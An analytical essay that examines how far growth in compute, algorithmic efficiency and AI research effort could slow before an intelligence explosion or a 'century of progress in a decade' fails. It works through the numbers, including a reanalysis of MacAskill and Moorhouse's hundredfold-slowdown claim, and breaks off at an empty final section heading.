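# How much AI progress would have to slow for an intelligence explosion to fail

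## What grows during an AI takeoff, and what it would mean for it to fail

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, and progress becomes far faster than before. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean both the transition from AI that can do much of this research to AI far beyond human ability and the time it takes.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and run on them, so they finish each new design sooner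 than the last. Either explosion could happen without the other.

Good's argument includes no growth rates, but modern forecasts extrapolate the recent growth of computing power, algorithms and research labour. How much these could slow before the predicted outcome failed to occur depends on which quantity is considered, what counts as slowing, and what that outcome is.

### The inputs

Developers get better AI by using more computing power (compute) or by improving the software, as Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Developers get more compute by spending more on chips or by waiting for hardware researchers to make better ones.

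An AI company uses training compute to create a model and inference compute to run it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that inference compute is what matters for automating research, since it limits how much AI labour a company can put to work. The company also uses experimental compute to test ideas. For example, a researcher with a new training method has to train some models with it to find out whether it works. Chips that are running experiments cannot run AI researchers at the same time, so these uses compete.

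Software covers nearly everything else, from the structure of the model and the training algorithm to the programs that let a finished model use tools. The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If this year's methods can match last year's model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. This measure misses some progress, such as a technique that lets a model do something no earlier model could do with any amount of compute. But the two kinds of gain are partly interchangeable, because a developer who can train the old model with less compute can use the compute saved to train a bigger one. Some writers count data as part of software, while Cunningham and colleagues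 list it as a separate input because it could run short.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that quadruples its chips and triples its algorithmic efficiency has twelve times the effective compute, so it can train a model that would have needed twelve times as much compute with the old algorithms. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier forecasting model in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. The conversion is safest for modest changes. It is a much bigger assumption that a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency on a fixed stock of chips would be worth the same as a thousandfold gain in chips.

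The last input is research effort, the research-relevant thinking done by humans and AI systems, counted in equivalent human researchers. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse measure the AI part as the number of people working remotely who would make the same contribution.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 copies of a model that does research as well as a person. If it doubles its chips, it can run 2,000. If its engineers then find a way to run each copy on half the compute, it can run 4,000. AI labour is therefore compute multiplied by efficiency, which is the equation in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The company could instead keep 1,000 copies and make each one smarter, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would often be more useful. They still count copies, as a conservative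 baseline. Ord objects that models that count copies describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows but their ability stays fixed, and leave out the growth of intelligence itself.

Human parity is the point at which AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers. It matters because growth in AI effort raises the total more when AI supplies a larger share of it. Suppose AI research effort triples every year while the number of human researchers stays flat. When AI supplies one percent of the total, a year of tripling raises the total by two percent, which hardly anyone would notice. At parity, a year of tripling doubles the total, even though AI effort is growing no faster than before.

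### What "twice as slow" means

The same growth can go by several numbers. Take something that triples every year. Its yearly growth factor is 3. Its yearly percentage growth is 200%, since it adds twice its starting size. Its doubling time is about seven and a half months. Its log growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, is about 1.10. (In the textbook formula for exponential growth, e^(kt), the log growth rate is the k.)

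Now make the growth "twice as slow". The result depends on which number one halves:

| | Yearly factor | Yearly percentage | Doubling time | Log growth rate | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original growth | 3 | 200% | 7.6 months | 1.10 | 59,049-fold |
| Halve the percentage | 2 | 100% | 12 months | 0.69 | 1,024-fold |
| Halve the log growth rate | 1.73 | 73% | 15.1 months | 0.55 | 243-fold |
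| Halve the factor | 1.5 | 50% | 20.5 months | 0.41 | 58-fold |

After a decade, the most generous reading of "half as fast" leaves almost eighteen times as much growth as the harshest. Halving the growth factor is also a poor measure of a slowdown because halving it again, from 1.5 to 0.75, would mean shrinkage instead of slower growth.

The log growth rate is the best measure of a slowdown. Dividing it by any number makes every doubling take that many times as long, so halving it matches what most people mean by half speed. It also stays consistent when quantities are multiplied together. Suppose compute triples every year and algorithmic efficiency doubles, so that effective compute grows sixfold. If both log growth rates halve, the log growth rate of effective compute halves too. If both percentage growth rates halve instead, compute doubles and efficiency grows by half, so effective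 compute triples. Its percentage growth falls from 500% to 200%, a drop of more than half. Percentages therefore don't consistently measure how much AI progress as a whole has slowed.

### Four outcomes under one name

Writers disagree about how fast AI progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, call any threshold fairly arbitrary and decline to set one. A more basic problem is that people use the term for different kinds of outcomes.

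The weakest outcome is that total research effort grows faster than it does now. Total effort grows at the average of the human and AI growth rates, weighted by each group's share of the effort, so it grows faster than the human workforce whenever AI effort does. Only a drastic slowdown in AI progress could prevent that. MacAskill and Moorhouse refer to this outcome when they claim that AI progress could slow a hundredfold and research effort would still grow far faster than before.

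A much more demanding outcome is a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a large, sustained speed-up like this a "technology explosion", and they illustrate the pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. A technology explosion covers technology in general, so it depends on drug trials and laboratory equipment as well as thinking. Research effort has to rise far enough to make progress ten times as fast, and then keep rising as discoveries get harder. Growth could easily be faster than today's and still not be enough.

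The third outcome, which concerns AI alone, is that several years of AI progress happen in one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) defines a year of progress as what compute and software together have recently delivered in a year. It assumes that software supplied half of that, so three years of progress from software alone would require AI researchers to produce six years' worth of software improvements. Whether this happens depends on how big a jump in speed automation brings and how long the higher speed lasts before improvements run out. Progress does not have to keep accelerating. If automation made software improve ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring five years of progress from software alone.

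Last, AI systems might be enough to keep progress accelerating even when outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if each improvement helps to find the next one by more than the next one has become harder to find, so it depends on the returns to research rather than on how fast progress is. If AI software took ten years to double, then nine, then a little over eight, it would be accelerating by itself, but it would take a very long time to reach three years of progress in one year.

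"Accelerating" also has more than one meaning. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year adds more than the year before, but its relative rate stays constant. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) heard a definition in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, resulting in exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues would count steady exponential growth as the borderline case, just short of self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the even stricter case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

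Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. Let A stand for AI capability, and let its speed of improvement be proportional to A raised to some power p. Growth is exponential if p equals 1 and slower than exponential if p is below 1. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. Economists' models usually have this form, so in them any faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. But if the speed of improvement is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, growth outruns every exponential and A still never becomes infinite at any date. Ord adds that a real singularity would need the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. A forecast of infinite capability can therefore fail while a forecast of acceleration comes true. *What Improves, Who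 Drives It* (2026) similarly argues that evidence of AI systems improving themselves over a few generations is not yet evidence that the gains will compound.

### Ways to slow down

In a uniform slowdown, the log growth rates of compute, algorithms and research effort all fall by the same factor, so events happen in the same order but more slowly. A large enough slowdown must therefore prevent the outcomes that have a deadline, which are a century of progress in a decade and several years of progress in one year. Faster growth in research effort has no deadline, but it has to outpace the growth of the human workforce, which the slowdown doesn't change.

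A uniform slowdown is easy to calculate but not very likely. More plausibly, one input slows, for example because power or money for new data centres runs short. The effect on overall progress then depends on how much the other inputs rely on that one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so a chip shortage slows algorithmic progress too, and software cannot take off by itself. Forethought's simulation of a software explosion holds compute fixed, but progress continues because a growing supply of AI thinking can partly make up for the missing chips. The two models make opposite assumptions about whether thinking can replace experiments, and this difference accounts for much of the disagreement about takeoff.

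The remaining possibility is that the inputs grow on schedule but each unit of research yields less. Economists distinguish two reasons. One is "fishing out", in which researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Thorstad's example is medicine, where the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell steeply between the 1950s and the 2000s. The other is "stepping on toes", in which many researchers working at once duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. A forecaster who watched only chips, budgets and the number of AI researchers would miss both. This kind of slowdown bears most directly on Good's argument, because it can stop the loop even when nothing is in short supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a case in which a first generation of AI researchers finds ways to double the performance of the next, the second manages only a 1.5-fold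 improvement, and progress levels off after a brief burst.

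## The claim that growth could slow a hundredfold

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that if AI research effort keeps growing at anything like its present rate until it matches human research effort, the total will then grow much faster than human research ever has. Their argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself. They estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year and human research effort about 4%. They think this gap is wide enough that their conclusion would hold even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold.

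### From cheaper models to 25-fold growth

The estimate starts with the price of running a model. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-3.5. By early 2025, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, cost about $0.04 per million tokens and scored 73.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 64.8 for GPT-3.5. The price of GPT-3.5's level of performance had fallen 500-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as a fall of around tenfold a year. They are rounding down, since a 500-fold fall over about 27 months is closer to fifteenfold a year.

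The computing power available for running models also grows, by "very roughly" 2.5-fold a year. The combined processing power of Nvidia's AI chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. As a cross-check, the major AI companies' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year, and the processing power a dollar bought was growing about 1.35-fold a year. Together these suggest growth of about 2.7-fold a year.

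If each copy of a model costs a tenth as much to run and there is 2.5 times as much compute, companies can run 25 times as many copies. To estimate the effect on research effort, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research keeps the same share of compute, and that companies use the extra compute to run more copies instead of letting each copy think for longer. They also assume that effort rises in proportion to the number of copies, though they acknowledge that this is debatable.

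They think 25-fold is probably too low, partly because it measures only the number of copies, not any gain from making each one smarter. It also excludes improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use. Anthropic informally estimates that these are worth another threefold a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

The estimated tenfold yearly fall in running costs may also be too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level of performance. Effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, which seems consistent with a tenfold fall in running costs. But according to a footnote in the June 2025 preprint, halving both the size of a language model and its training data halves the cost of running it and cuts the cost of training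 it to a quarter. Training efficiency therefore has to improve fourfold to halve the running cost. On that basis, a tenfold gain in effective training compute cuts running costs only about 3.2-fold, and AI research effort grows eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. The same footnote cites experiments with a simple board game that fit the original rule better, so theory doesn't settle the matter, and the case for a tenfold fall rests mainly on prices.

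Prices fall partly because chips improve, and better chips also contribute to the 2.5-fold growth in compute, so multiplying the two figures counts some hardware progress twice. Removing the yearly 1.35-fold gain in processing power per dollar from the price trend lowers the 25-fold figure to between 18- and 19-fold, which is still far more than 4%.

### The growth table and the 600-fold gap

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as the supply of power, probably within a decade. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at its current rate relative to compute, it will rise about 1,000-fold over the same period. Their moderate scenario spreads these gains over ten years. Their rapid scenario adds a software feedback loop, in which AI researchers improve AI software and so create better AI researchers. They give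 such a loop roughly even odds of making progress accelerate.

| | Current yearly growth | Moderate scenario (no feedback loop) | Rapid scenario (software feedback loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold (10,000-fold in ten years) | 2.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2-fold (1,000-fold) | 8-fold (a billionfold) |
| Compute for running models | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold (10,000-fold) | 2.5-fold (10,000-fold) |
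| AI research effort | at least 25-fold | at least 12-fold (10¹¹-fold) | at least 50-fold (10¹⁷-fold) |
| Human researchers | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| AI growth compared with human growth | at least 600 times faster | at least 300 times faster | at least 1,000 times faster |

In the two scenarios, growth in AI research effort is the product of the three rows above it. For current growth, the product would be about 34-fold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse use 25-fold.

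Immediately after the table, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if AI progress becomes slower "by a factor of 100x", the combined research labour of humans and AI will still grow far faster than before. Nothing in the table is nearly that slow. Even in their conservative scenario for the decade after human parity, with no feedback loop and no further growth in training compute, AI research effort grows fivefold a year. The hundredfold figure seems to come from the table's bottom row, in which AI effort grows 600 times faster than human effort. Growth that fast could slow by a factor of 100 and still be six times faster than the growth in human effort.

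The number 600 is a ratio of percentages. Something that grows 25-fold in a year increases by 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% annual growth of human research effort. The same calculation gives 275 for the moderate scenario and 1,225 for the rapid one, which the paper rounds to 300 and 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but percentages exaggerate the gap when one quantity grows much faster than the other. By log growth rates, the measure that matches doubling times, AI research effort grows about 82 times faster than human effort. After a hundredfold slowdown, the choice of measure determines whether AI effort still grows faster than the human workforce. Dividing the percentage by 100 leaves AI effort growing 24% a year, while dividing the log growth rate by 100 leaves it growing about 3%, slower than the human workforce.

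### Why human parity matters

The claim is about total research effort, so it is weak while AI does only a small part of the research. If AI does a thousandth of all research, a year of 25-fold growth in AI effort raises the total's growth only from 4% to 6.4%. If AI does half of all research, the same 25-fold growth makes the total grow thirteenfold.

At current rates, little time would pass between those two points. AI effort that starts at a thousandth of human effort and grows 25-fold a year reaches parity in a little over two years. But a slowdown before parity also delays parity, and at 24% growth a year the same climb takes about three decades. The claim that growth could slow a hundredfold is therefore most persuasive if AI gets close to human parity before slowing down.

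MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades and perhaps well within one. Their evidence is mostly how quickly models have improved on tests of science, programming and machine-learning research, though they accept that doing well on such tests is different from doing research. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it sets for employees. Because parity concerns the total, a huge number of copies could in principle reach it even if each falls short of an employee. But the result suggests that AI systems can't yet replace researchers one for one.

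### The input rates in 2026

Newer estimates of how much running costs fall each year range from slightly below tenfold to far above it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In less than eighteen months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, a rate of more than eightyfold a year. Epoch AI has also reported yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance.

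Other measurements are less dramatic. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so Epoch AI calculated that the total cost had fallen about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. In the same analysis, it estimated the general trend at "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a competition exam.

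The next table combines some of these rates with 2.5-fold growth in compute.

| Yearly fall in running cost | Basis | Growth in AI research effort | Times faster than human effort, by percentage | Times faster, by log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | AIME 2024, cited in *The Price of Progress* | 8-fold | 177 | 53 |
| 5-fold | FrontierMath, Epoch AI | 12.5-fold | 288 | 64 |
| 10-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse | 25-fold | 600 | 82 |
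| 13-fold | Epoch AI (September 2026) | 32.5-fold | 788 | 89 |
| 24.5-fold | MATH 500, cited in *The Price of Progress* | 61-fold | 1,506 | 105 |

The ratio between the growth of AI and human research effort varies more than eightfold between the top and bottom rows when growth is measured in percentages, but only twofold when it is measured in log growth rates. The exact "600 times faster" figure therefore doesn't deserve much weight. The underlying argument doesn't depend on it, because AI effort grows many times faster than human effort in every row.

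All these rates describe tasks that models can already do, mostly exams. MacAskill and Moorhouse need the rate at which human-level research will get cheaper after parity, which nobody can measure yet. Because the rates differ even from one maths exam to another, the rate for research may also differ from the average.

Estimates of compute have stayed closer to the original figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also estimated that the total tripled in 2025, and that companies installed 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024.

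The most recent figures are from October 2026, when Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. When yearly additions to a stock grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock should therefore fall gradually from threefold towards 2.5-fold, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse chose.

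Raw processing power may understate how many AI workers the chips can support, because running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data, both of which have improved quickly. Taking these into account, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for processing power. Multiplying 4.6 by the full fall in prices would count some hardware gains twice, because better hardware is one of the reasons prices fell.

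It is harder to predict how much of this capacity will go to research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A company whose chips are fully booked has to choose between serving customers and running AI researchers, so the research share, which MacAskill and Moorhouse assume is constant, could rise or fall. The leading developers can also increase their computing power faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, though only for a while, since they can't use more chips than exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

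Training compute has also grown about as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. They used 4.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four- to sixfold. Growth in the inputs has therefore not weakened the argument.

### Objections to the comparison and the trends

One objection is that the comparison between AI and human researchers is unfair, because the AI figure includes every gain in compute and efficiency while the human figure is little more than a headcount. Human researchers also get faster computers and better software every year, so their research effort grows by more than 4%.

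This is a good objection to the number 600. Because the human growth rate is so small, a modest correction changes the ratio a lot. If better tools made human researchers 10% more productive each year, human effort would grow by about 14% a year, and 600 would fall to roughly 170. The objection weakens the conclusion much less, because 14% is still tiny compared with 2,400%. Many of the tools would also help AI researchers, and tools that help both groups equally don't change the gap between them.

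A more serious problem is that the trends depend on one another. Companies buy chips because they expect better models, so if algorithmic progress stalled, investors would probably lose interest and spending on compute would slow too. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that compute and algorithms complement each other in training, so one can't simply extrapolate from large gains in only one of them.

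The claim about a hundredfold slowdown already assumes that AI progress as a whole slows down, so the dependence between the trends doesn't contradict it. But the dependence affects how likely a big slowdown is. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that for business to go on as usual, the trends in training, efficiency and compute must all "effectively grind to a halt". If the trends were independent, each would have to stall for its own reason. Since they are linked, a stall in one could slow the others.

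Critics also point out that new technologies often improve very quickly at first and then slow down. The cost of sequencing a genome, for example, fell rapidly and then more slowly. In early 2025 there were signs that progress in language models might be slowing too. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was large and expensive but only modestly better than its predecessors, and the company soon announced that it would remove the model from its API.

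Moorhouse accepted much of this in answering critics, agreeing that nobody can blithely assume the trends will continue, that GPT-4.5 was pretty disappointing, and that very early dates for human-level AI had become less likely. But Moorhouse replied that compute for the main stage of training had already grown about a hundred-million-fold since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that performance had kept improving predictably over nearly all of that range. A trend that has lasted so long will presumably break at some point, but its history alone gives no reason to expect the break right away. New sources of improvement can also take over as old ones fade, although Moorhouse admitted that the paper gives no specific reasons to expect this.

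So far, the data on prices support Moorhouse. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that prices were falling faster than the paper assumed. The data on chips are less favourable, because growth in sales is well below its 2023 peak. Neither trend is close to a hundredfold slowdown.

Moorhouse also conceded that good benchmark scores don't translate directly into useful work. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's job a thousand times faster, the researcher gets at most 25% more done, because the other four fifths take as long as before. In the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a century of technological progress in a decade "likely" if companies keep scaling AI. Moorhouse was more cautious in reply to critics, describing a large acceleration of technology after human parity as plausible, though not overwhelmingly likely.

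MacAskill and Moorhouse are also more cautious in Forethought's current web version of the paper than in the June 2025 preprint. They now warn that scaling alone might very plausibly start to give "markedly less and less impressive results". They see signs that the returns to scaling up pretraining, the main stage of training, are diminishing faster than before, and that a larger share of the improvement now comes from training models to reason. They add that those gains must eventually slow too, in line with growth in total training compute. The preprint contains none of this. It also describes parity with the best human researchers as fairly likely in "the coming years", which the web version changes to "the coming decade or two". The sentence about a hundredfold slowdown is the same in both.

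The new caveat describes a different failure from the one in that sentence. Compute and algorithms could grow on schedule and still give smaller and smaller improvements in what models can do, so AI might take much longer to reach human parity, or stop short of it. A hundredfold margin in the inputs doesn't rule this out.

### A stronger version of the claim

People have since repeated the claim in a stronger form, saying that an intelligence explosion would still happen even if the trends slowed by a factor of 100. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote only that total research effort would grow much faster than before. Cutting 25-fold annual growth, or 2,400%, by a factor of 100 leaves 24% a year. That is much faster than 4%, but far short of the yearly doubling they think a century of progress in a decade would require. The stronger version also tends to omit the condition about human parity, which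 makes it sound as if AI progress could slow a hundredfold today and still set off an explosion.

One supporter who repeated the claim also wrote that 25-fold growth a year for ten years comes to a 95-trillion-fold increase. A reader asked whether the supporter would bet money on any near-term predictions. The supporter offered to bet that US GDP would grow by at least 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years. The reader found this absurdly timid for someone who expected an explosion, and quoted the 95-trillion figure back. The supporter replied that the figure was an illustration of exponential growth, not a prediction, and put the chance of 10% GDP growth by 2029 at less than half. In the original paper's conservative scenario, the increase is much smaller, at about ten-million-fold in the decade after parity.

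A cautious bet on GDP is consistent with what MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, because research effort can multiply many times over while factories, experiments and regulators hold back the economy, and the date of human parity is uncertain. The bet is less consistent with the view that an explosion would survive almost any slowdown, since someone who believed that would have little reason to ask for fifteen years.

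## How much slowdown a century of progress in a decade could survive

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of technological progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over those ten years, or roughly one doubling a year. By the equation behind that estimate, AI could slow down until the log growth rate of research effort was about a quarter of its present level, and the decade would still bring a century of progress. It would bring less than that if either the log growth rate or the percentage growth rate fell to a hundredth of its present level.

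### Two hundredfold slowdowns

At its original growth rate of 25-fold a year, AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months. Cutting the percentage growth rate a hundredfold, from 2,400% to 24% a year, lengthens the doubling time to 3.2 years, which is only a fifteenfold slowdown. Cutting the log growth rate a hundredfold instead leaves effort growing about 3.3% a year and doubling every 21.5 years.

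If AI now supplies 1% as much research effort as humans do, it would match them in about a year and a half if its effort grew 25-fold a year, and in about 26 years if it grew 24% a year. At 3.3% a year it would never catch up, because human effort grows faster. After a century, AI would supply only about 0.5% as much as humans.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade soon after parity and allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort turns into technology. A slowdown before parity therefore delays the decade but doesn't reduce the progress made in it, which depends on how fast research effort grows after the decade begins.

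### From research effort to technology

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an "idea production function", an equation that economists use to relate research to growth:

growth rate of A = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. S is research effort, and a is a constant that sets the units. λ ("stepping on toes") and β ("fishing out") represent the two kinds of diminishing returns.

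If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it about 30 times as fast. λ is hard to measure. They cite one study that supports a value above 0.5, and they also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent effect of crowding comes from a decline in average ability as research draws in more people. Copies of an AI model don't get less able as their number grows, so λ could be closer to 1 for AI.

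β measures how much harder research gets as technology advances. At their value of 2.4, a doubling of A cuts the speed of progress from a given amount of effort by about 80%. Technology can then grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing too. With effort growing 4% a year, the equation gives steady progress of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, close to what rich economies have managed. A century at that pace multiplies A by about 3.5.

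The value of β is based on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which divides US productivity growth by the effective number of researchers. That number is spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell somewhat, so growth per researcher fell 41-fold. It has halved about every 13 years, so the US has to double its research effort that often to keep productivity growth constant.

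Research has also become less productive in narrower fields. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. However, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and so did research on cotton yields on one of two measures.

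Output per researcher can fall quickly even in a field where each doubling of the technology slows further progress only a little. It fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chip density was growing about 35% a year, so the fall was spread over many more doublings. Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2 for chips, which means that a doubling of chip density makes further progress about 13% slower for a given effort. They put it at 3.4 for the whole economy, where a doubling of technology makes further progress more than 90% slower. (MacAskill and Moorhouse start from a later figure of 3.1 and lower it to 2.4, because with λ at 0.75 crowding explains part of the decline in output per researcher.) An explosion in general technology is therefore much harder to achieve than one in a field like chips.

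Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the interpretation of these trends in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to nearly all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research spending had risen, as had patents weighted by citations. A given percentage increase in a firm's research budget also bought a larger percentage increase in patents than before. Firms that patented more still grew faster, but the part of firms' growth unrelated to their patents had weakened.

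Patents are an imperfect stand-in for ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be ones that nobody patents. But if they are right, it isn't obviously good news for a technology explosion. A lower β would make discoveries cheaper. It would also mean that something other than a shortage of discoveries has been holding productivity back, and more AI researchers might do little about that. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests several candidates, including the slow spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, an ageing population, and large companies that use political connections to keep out competitors. (Goldschlag, a co-author of the patent study, works there.)

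### Ten years of progress at different speeds

MacAskill and Moorhouse publish results for only a few growth rates, but the equation is easy to solve for any of them. Set A and S to 1 at the start of the decade, so that a is 0.0125, and let the log growth rate of effort be g. After ten years:

A^β = 1 + βa × (e^(10λg) − 1) ÷ (λg)

For fivefold growth, g is 1.61 and λg is 1.21. The right-hand side is then about 4,340, so A is about 33. At 1.25% growth a year, technology would take roughly 280 years to grow that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse solved this case numerically and report a somewhat larger gain of about 50-fold, or more than 300 years of progress.

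The table below applies the same steps to other growth rates. The results are new calculations, except for the fivefold case, which comes from the paper.

| Yearly growth in research effort | Slowdown from 25-fold, by log growth rate | Slowdown, by percentage | Years' worth of progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | none | none | 660 |
| 5-fold | 2 times | 6 times | 280 |
| 2.2-fold | 4.1 times | 20 times | 100 |
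| 2-fold | 4.6 times | 24 times | 81 |
| 24% | 15 times | 100 times | 19 |
| 3.3% | 100 times | about 730 times | 10 |

A century of progress in a decade could survive a four- to fivefold cut in the log growth rate, which is equivalent to a 20- to 24-fold cut in the percentage growth rate. It could not survive a hundredfold cut in either. If the percentage growth rate fell a hundredfold, progress would run at about twice its normal pace. If the log growth rate fell that much, the decade would bring only an ordinary amount of progress.

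The range comes from the difference between this calculation, in which effort must grow 2.2-fold a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of about one doubling a year. They imagine research effort jumping 21.5-fold at the outset, enough to make progress ten times as fast immediately, and then growing 40% a year to offset fishing out, for a total increase of about 620-fold over the decade. The 40% is ten times the normal 4%, but ten years of 40% growth is only a 29-fold increase, while a hundred years of 4% growth is 50-fold. Correcting this raises the total to about 1,100-fold, very close to a doubling every year.

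Without the initial jump, effort has to grow even more, because the early years contribute so little. If effort grows 2.2-fold a year, it rises about 2,700-fold over the decade. The first five years bring about 22 years' worth of progress and the last five bring 78, so a slowdown halfway through would greatly reduce the total.

The table starts from roughly the present level of research effort, but at parity AI and human researchers together supply twice that. Counting both groups makes almost no difference to the rows at 2.2-fold and above, because AI soon contributes far more than humans do. It raises the 24% row from 19 years to about 22, and the last row from 10 to about 15, nearly all of it from the one-off doubling.

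The result also doesn't depend much on the value of λ. If λ is 1 and β rises to match the historical record, effort has to grow about 2.0-fold a year. If λ is 0.5, it has to grow about 2.8-fold. The log growth rate could therefore fall by a factor of a little under five in the first case and a little over three in the second.

Even without diminishing returns, when progress is proportional to effort, a century of progress in a decade requires effort to average ten times its present level, which takes growth of about 44% a year. At 24% a year, effort averages three and a half times its present level, so the decade brings 35 years of progress. No plausible choice of λ and β makes the hundredfold version hold.

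In their conclusion, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a much more modest claim than the sentence about a hundredfold slowdown. They write that even if improvements "slow to half their rate", AI could still overtake human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. Halving the log growth rate turns 25-fold growth into fivefold growth, the rate in their conservative scenario, which the table credits with nearly three centuries of progress. They add that growth could be less than half as fast as that and still deliver the century. Halving the rate a second time leaves 2.24-fold growth and about 103 years of progress, so by this calculation two halvings leave almost no margin.

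All of this takes the growth of research effort as given. If AI speeds up its own improvement, that growth gets faster during the decade, and a slow start matters less.

### Experiments, equipment and waiting

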